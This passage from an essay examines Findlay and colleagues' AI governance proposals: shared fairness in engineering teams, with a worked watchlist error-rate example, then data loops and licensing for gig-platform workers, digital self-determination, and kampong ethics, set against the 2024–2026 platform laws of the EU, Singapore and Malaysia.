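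They meet before the engineer trains the model, and agree that an innocent person should be equally likely to end up on a watchlist in every district. They then divide the work: the police explain how they patrolled, the engineer measures how often the model wrongly flags people in each district, the team leader allows time for this, and the account manager changes the contract so that delivery can wait for the results.

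The engineer may find a large difference between districts, and the team leader may still insist on delivering. Findlay and Seah want employees in this position to be able to object without seeming disloyal, well before they have to consider whistleblowing. The whole group shares the duty to raise the alarm, so a junior engineer should not have to do it alone.

In the workshop's version, however, the client refuses to identify past bias. The company can turn down the work, but shared fairness gives it no power over the police. Findlay and Seah ask how far shared responsibility extends once a company has sold its model, and how anyone could enforce it, but they do not answer either question. The people who might end up on the watchlist have no place in the discussion, although the researchers planned to include users later.

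### Managers, blame and the meaning of fairness

Shared fairness depends on the consent of senior and middle managers, who control the deadlines and contracts that participants complained about. Findlay and Seah admit that managers may be reluctant to give up power, but argue that they can benefit in return, because a company with an inclusive and tested approach to ethics will find it easier to recruit talented staff. The prospect of improving internal training persuaded one organisation to take part.

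A company may host a workshop to help it recruit, but recruitment is a weaker reason to let engineers delay a profitable contract. A company could also earn the reputation that attracts recruits by holding workshops and then ignoring what was said in them. The data governance council mentioned in the March workshop suggests that legal liability may be a stronger incentive, which fits Findlay's view that ethics needs binding rules alongside it.

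If managers attend, they hear about their junior staff's experiences directly, but those staff may speak less freely. Keeping managers out does not remove the problem, because project teams have leaders too. Participants also need to know what the session is for, since an employee might be less candid in an audit. Findlay and Seah say they do not intend to evaluate anyone's compliance, but *AI Ethics Hub 4 Asia*, the web page where their centre, CAIDG, presented the project, offers organisations "an educational and audit facility".

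Sharing responsibility could also mean that nobody has to answer for the result. Findlay and Seah reply that a group can share responsibility and still assign individual duties to its members. In the police example, the engineer would have to answer for a missing test. It is less clear who would answer if the whole group saw the results and agreed to deliver an unfair system. Something similar happened with the broken protocol, when a participant objected and everyone carried on.

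A team could share the duty to raise problems while one named person has the authority to stop the work and the duty to explain any decision to continue. This would be closer to the clear lines of accountability that AI Singapore (2026), a national AI programme, sought at a roundtable on responsibility among developers, deployers and others. But the named person would resemble the individual guarantor of fairness whom Findlay and Seah reject.

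Written records of ethical problems would help establish who knew what, but *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) notes that practitioners may resist keeping them, either to avoid personal responsibility or because they fear legal trouble or bad publicity if outsiders see the documents. A safe way to raise objections would therefore have to protect the people who put them in writing.

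Findlay and Seah also leave fairness undefined. They accept that fairness can mean different things for procedures, algorithms and outcomes, but believe that people understand it intuitively and can apply it to the decisions they face. Intuition may be enough when an injustice is obvious, but it helps less when two reasonable ideas of fairness conflict.

Two hypothetical districts have 1,000 residents each. In the north, 100 residents will commit a burglary, and in the south, 50 will. The model flags 80% of future burglars and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else in both districts, so the team has met its agreed standard. But it flags 170 people in the north, of whom 90 are innocent (53%), and 135 in the south, of whom 95 are innocent (70%). Southerners on the watchlist could fairly complain that the police have less reason to suspect them than northerners on it. The team would have to choose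 between equal error rates and an equal share of innocent people among those flagged, and the method gives no guidance on how to choose.

Madaio, Stark and colleagues, whom Findlay and Seah cite, took a more concrete approach by designing an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They warned that people may misuse checklists that are not based on practitioners' needs. A team could use such a checklist to make sure it discusses particular questions, but it would still have to settle disagreements about the answers.

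By January 2021, Findlay and Seah had spoken to the same participants a second time and were planning a third stage. CAIDG's staff profile of Josephine Seah lists a follow-up paper by the two, *Communicating Ethics across the AI Ecosystem*, from July 2021. Seah's post at the centre ended that month. The centre also reused the conversation format to study how intellectual property law affects AI innovation in Singapore. The 2020 papers report no trial comparing the decisions of a working team that used shared fairness on a real project with those of another team. Such tests are rare in this field. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments.

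## Giving affected people information and bargaining power

The shared fairness workshops included people who build and sell AI systems but not the people those systems are used to assess. In other work, Findlay starts with people outside the company, such as delivery riders and bank customers, and asks what they would need to know before they could bargain over their data.

### What platforms know about their workers

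Findlay and Seah (2020), in *Data Imperialism*, examine companies that match workers with jobs through an app. A rider who delivers a meal also produces secondary data, which are by-products such as routes, waiting times and customer ratings that others can reuse. Findlay and Seah call this "dual value production", a term they borrow from the researcher Niels van Doorn. The platform takes a cut of the delivery fee and can also use the data to predict traffic or sell it through brokers. The rider usually does not know what the app records or who receives it.

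Riders who cannot see this data can hardly judge what their labour is worth. Findlay and Seah cite research on Uber drivers who did a lot of unpaid work to check that the company had calculated their pay correctly. Riders who do not know that their data is traded also cannot ask for a limit on the trade or a share of the proceeds.

The paper has stronger evidence about pay than about the data trade. Findlay and Seah don't estimate what a platform earns from secondary data, and their scheme begins with a survey of how much of it platforms produce. If the trade is small, riders would gain little by bargaining over it, but they would still benefit from knowing how the app sets their pay.

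Findlay and Seah argue that data becomes valuable when somebody captures and uses it, so they would rather change who can see workers' data than make workers its owners. Their regulator would examine the decisions that an algorithm supports, which lets them avoid the debate over whether outsiders can realistically audit the algorithm itself. They see merit in trade unions and worker-owned platforms, but fear that older forms of collective bargaining, which dealt with hours and output, would miss the value that companies now extract from data.

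### The licensing scheme

Findlay and Seah propose that a state agency license platforms and make data transparency a condition of the licence. The agency would act as the public authority in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. With help from data protection authorities and the platforms, it would survey the personal data that each platform automatically produces about workers and customers. It would then take advice on technology for passing this information back to those workers and customers.

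To get its licence, a platform would have to agree with its workers, however their contracts classify them, on guidelines for using this data. The agency would approve the guidelines and could audit the platform at random. The guidelines would provide for data loops, through which workers would regularly learn what data about them the platform was producing and using, and the agency would teach workers how to analyse this information. The platform would also have to set up a "negotiation table" to mediate disputes over data, and the agency could intervene if mediation failed.

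For example, a hypothetical rider spends 40 hours a week on a delivery app and earns S$400. The agency's survey finds that the app tracks her position, times her waits outside restaurants and passes her routes to a mapping company. Under the guidelines, the platform sends her a weekly message with these facts, and she learns that she spent nine hours waiting. The platform advertises pay of almost S$13 an hour because it counts only the 31 hours she spent on deliveries, but she earned S$10 an hour over all 40. At the negotiation table, she can use these figures to ask for waiting pay, and she can object to the transfer of her routes. If the platform leaves the mapping company out of its messages, a random audit may expose the omission.

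The platform may still refuse, and Findlay and Seah do not specify whether the agency could then impose terms or withdraw the licence. They accept that information alone does not create market power, and look to other pressures, such as consumer campaigns that threaten a platform's reputation. Workers can also create pressure by acting together. In one of Findlay and Seah's examples, Uber and Lyft drivers at an airport near Washington coordinated their use of the apps to trigger surge prices.

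### Compulsory participation and its problems

Findlay and Seah call their model "inclusive, participatory self-regulation". Under this model, unlike the voluntary codes they criticise, a platform could not operate without rules, and it would have to agree them with its workers and answer to an agency for keeping them. This would still be self-regulation in the sense that the platform and its workers, rather than the state, would work out the content of the rules.

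Findlay and Seah expect compulsion to matter most at the start. They foresee a gradual move from command and control to enforced self-regulation as platforms discover the benefits of openness. They rely here on Braithwaite's view that most participants eventually comply willingly. But an agency that relaxed enforcement too early could leave workers with little to rely on except the platform's goodwill.

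They also recognise that platforms, and even regulators, could use their greater knowledge to dominate workers and capture the process. To prevent this, they propose training, simple tools for analysing data, and having government agencies and labour organisations guarantee workers a place in designing and running the scheme. But they do not say how workers would choose their representatives. A full-time rider may want waiting pay, while a student who works two evenings a week may prefer more jobs. Without a rule for choosing representatives, a platform could settle its guidelines with whichever riders asked for least.

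Organised labour is one possible answer, and Findlay soon wrote about it more favourably. In *Data Reuse and its Impacts on Digital Labour Platforms*, Choo and Findlay (2021) describe organising as a way for gig workers to assert their own priorities for data. They add that organising will not be enough unless public campaigns explain how companies reuse data and what people can do about it.

Findlay and Seah want each worker's loop to carry only that worker's data, and any information on general trends to be aggregated. This protects the privacy of the rider's colleagues and customers, but she cannot tell from her own data whether the app pays other riders more for the same trip. To find out, she needs pooled data, which somebody has to hold. Workers might hold it themselves through the kind of body discussed in *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance*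 (2024).

Findlay and Seah leave the cost to arbitration between the state agency and the platform's managers. Workers would not take part, although a platform could pass its share on to them through lower pay.

### Digital self-determination

From 2021, Findlay extended the argument from platform workers to anyone whose data an organisation holds. In *The Paths to Digital Self-Determination*, Remolina and Findlay (2021) drew on existing theories of self-determination to ask whether it is still possible in a society that depends on data. Digital self-determination would give people and their communities a say in managing the data they generate. In *12 FAQs on Digital Self-Determination*, Findlay (2022) calls these people and communities "the first line of data access, management and use".

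Findlay includes communities because he thinks of data as messages between people. A record of a bank transfer, for example, concerns both the sender and the recipient, so neither can claim it as purely personal. Findlay therefore sets aside ownership and proposes that the people concerned negotiate with the organisations that want to use the data. The negotiations would take place in "safe digital spaces", where everyone can see what happens to the data and all parties have a duty to treat each other with respect.

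Findlay's 2022 action plan, *Driving Digital Self-determination*, comes closest to a procedure. For a bank that wants to reuse payment records, it would work roughly as follows. The bank identifies and keeps a register of everyone with an interest in the records. It explains what it holds and what it intends to do, and logs how it has carried out this duty. The bank and its customers agree on contact persons, a means of communication and a deadline for replies. They may appoint a data steward to make sure the bank regularly accounts for its conduct, and they try to talk through likely conflicts before these become serious.

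The plan has no voting rule or method for breaking a deadlock. It puts the customer's interests first, yet relies on compromise when interests clash. It also makes the most powerful party responsible for managing the register. Findlay wants the parties to maintain the register collectively, but a bank that manages it can easily overlook people such as those who receive its customers' payments.

Digital self-determination is much closer to ordinary self-regulation than the licensing scheme was. Findlay describes it as internal and consensual, and as an alternative to external command. The action plan gives the state a monitoring role and allows regulators to step in if necessary. But in a March 2024 post for the IDSD Network, an international network that promotes digital self-determination, Findlay compared the approach with a Franco-German-Italian proposal for mandatory self-regulation of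 advanced AI models. Findlay wrote that both had something in common with Braithwaite's model, but that digital self-determination put less emphasis on outside oversight and sanctions.

Findlay argues in an earlier post, IDSD Network's *The importance of Digital Self-Determination* (2024), that a profitable company might agree to negotiate because openness can serve its interests. A bank that tells customers what it knows about them may win their trust, get errors corrected and avoid heavier regulation. If a company still refuses, people can fall back on their legal rights, and regulators can compel it. The argument is more plausible for a bank whose customers can leave than for an app whose riders depend on it and so have less bargaining power.

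Findlay sees more leverage than this, and said in the 2023 interview with Hirdaramani that companies would collapse if people stopped generating data. Findlay also mentioned Apple's decision to let iPhone users opt out of tracking, which analysts expected to cost Facebook's owner, Meta, US$10 billion. Users could refuse so easily only because Apple, itself a very large company, had built the option into their phones. The same article reports that workers in Amsterdam successfully sued Uber over its lack of transparency. Those workers had the backing of a court, which a negotiation in a safe digital space does not provide.

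Findlay's centre tried out the idea in workshops on open finance, the sharing of financial data between institutions at a customer's request. Participants included bankers, financial technology specialists and regulators from Singapore and Switzerland, but the workshop summaries mention no customers' organisation. According to Zhang (2021), in *Executive Summary for Workshop 1 of CAIDG's Studio for Digital Self-Determination*, participants at the first session stressed the cost of keeping data safe and warned that even state mediation could arouse suspicion. Findlay later replied that the benefits of freer access would outweigh the cost, as Findlay believes they did when governments introduced compulsory licences for patents. The reply includes no estimate of the costs or benefits.

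Zhang (2022), in *Executive Summary for Workshop 2 of CAIDG's Studio for Digital Self-Determination*, records that participants at the second session doubted that people who click "agree" know what they have accepted. They left open who should be responsible for making open finance trustworthy. They also noted that companies in Singapore may withhold inferences they have drawn from a person's data. A rider could therefore receive her route history but not the reliability score an algorithm calculated from it.

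Others have since developed the idea further. The IDSD Network published six use cases in 2024, on subjects including migration, mobile money and disability, according to its *Empowering Our Digital Journey*. Its later roadmap, *From Principles to Practice*, recommends that organisations seek a continuing "social license" from affected people before reusing data for new purposes.

### Kampong ethics

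Findlay and Wong's kampong ethics concerns the purposes of AI as well as the data that goes into it. In *Kampong Ethics* (2022), they propose locating AI, and decisions about its design and regulation, within communities. They adopt the legal scholar Roger Cotterrell's view of community as social relationships of trust, so a kampong in their sense need not be a village. In a slide presentation, *CAIDG's World-First in Researching AI and Big Data Regulation*, Findlay also includes industrial and commercial communities. In a November 2021 talk, summarised by the IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, he argued that communities should determine the priorities and principles for AI, so that the market has less influence over its purpose.

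Suppose a housing estate is considering cameras that detect when an elderly resident falls. The residents know better than a ministry or a software company whether they would welcome the help or resent the intrusion. But neither the abstract of *Kampong Ethics* nor the IEAI's summary describes how residents would decide. They might vote or leave it to a committee, and they would first have to settle whether tenants and live-in domestic workers count as members of the community. Wong discussed public reasoning and online deliberation in a conference talk later that year, CAIDG's *Public Reasoning Towards Truth and Community Trust* (2022), which suggests one direction such a procedure could take.

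Dissent is harder to deal with, because if most residents want the cameras, an appeal to solidarity may make it more difficult for the others to object. The closest reply is the claim in Findlay's action plan for digital self-determination that people can strengthen their bonds by working through a conflict together. That may be true of many disputes, but someone who still refuses after a long discussion needs a right that the majority cannot override, and Findlay prefers to move the debate away from rights.

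Findlay and Wong present the kampong spirit as part of an Asian community identity, and reject the idea that one universal framework, often imported from the West, can suit every society. Leaders in Singapore made similar generalisations in the 1990s, when they appealed to "Asian values" to defend limits on individual freedoms. *Kampong Ethics* partly answers this concern by defining an "Asian" mode of governance as whatever arrangement maintains trust in the community concerned, rather than one fixed way of deciding. This definition avoids the stereotype but leaves little that is specifically Asian, since a town in Norway could apply the same test. In the interview with Hirdaramani, Findlay again generalised more broadly, suggesting that Buddhist societies might emphasise compassion more than rights.

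Some of Findlay's colleagues have looked for a more practical form of community involvement. *Auditing AI for Whom?* (Zhang, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2024), which Wong co-wrote without Findlay, proposes community-centred audits of AI. It too suggests that Asian cultures give priority to collective ideas of benefit and harm. The researchers tested the feasibility of such audits at a roundtable of experts in AI, AI governance and AI auditing. The experts remained optimistic but expected that local technology companies would be hard to persuade. Because the participants were experts, the roundtable could not show that residents would trust the audits.

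### Participation and platform law in 2026

Companies seldom give outsiders this kind of influence when they are free to choose. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared official advice with commercial practice, using 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten of them. The guidance recommended participation for purposes such as redistributing power, anticipating risks and allowing public scrutiny. In practice, companies involved people mainly for commercial reasons, such as improving a product for customers or complying with rules. The researchers found 99 of the survey participants through a paid online research platform, so the sample was not representative. But the result fits earlier work they cite, in which practitioners knew about public participation but rarely saw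 it at work, and named time and money among the obstacles.

These findings favour Findlay and Seah's compulsory scheme over Findlay's later, more consensual approach. Legislators have imposed some similar duties on platforms, though there is no evidence that they took them from Findlay.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, comes closest to what Findlay and Seah proposed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so it is too early to judge the results. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what data these systems collect and who receives it. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, and a human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers' representatives may bring in an expert to examine the systems, and a platform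 with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for this. This partly provides the training and analysis that Findlay and Seah wanted from an agency. The directive does not require platforms to hold a licence or to negotiate a share of the income from data.

Singapore's Platform Workers Act, in force since January 2025, deals mainly with injury compensation, retirement savings and representation. It allows platform work associations to negotiate collective agreements, which gives riders the recognised representatives missing from *Data Imperialism*. The Act has no equivalent of the European rules on automated management. Malaysia's gig work law goes a little further by requiring human review of some automated decisions, but the policy institute ISIS Malaysia says it does not create a full system of transparency and data protection for algorithmic control.

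About 70,000 people work for platforms in Singapore. Tech Policy Press' *How Platform Labor Laws Are Shaping Gig Work in Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Grab promised to make earnings fair and transparent and to consult drivers and their associations. It also reports that the demands of SG Riders, a grassroots group, include minimum fares and an end to acceptance and cancellation rates, which measure how often a rider takes or drops a job. The demands quoted don't include access to data, but riders would need it to show how these rates affect their pay.

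The imaginary rider could now ask an association to bargain for waiting pay. To support the claim with her own records, she would have to request them under the Personal Data Protection Act. The Act entitles people to see the data an organisation holds about them and to learn how it has used or disclosed that data over the past year. A data loop would send her the information every week without her having to ask.
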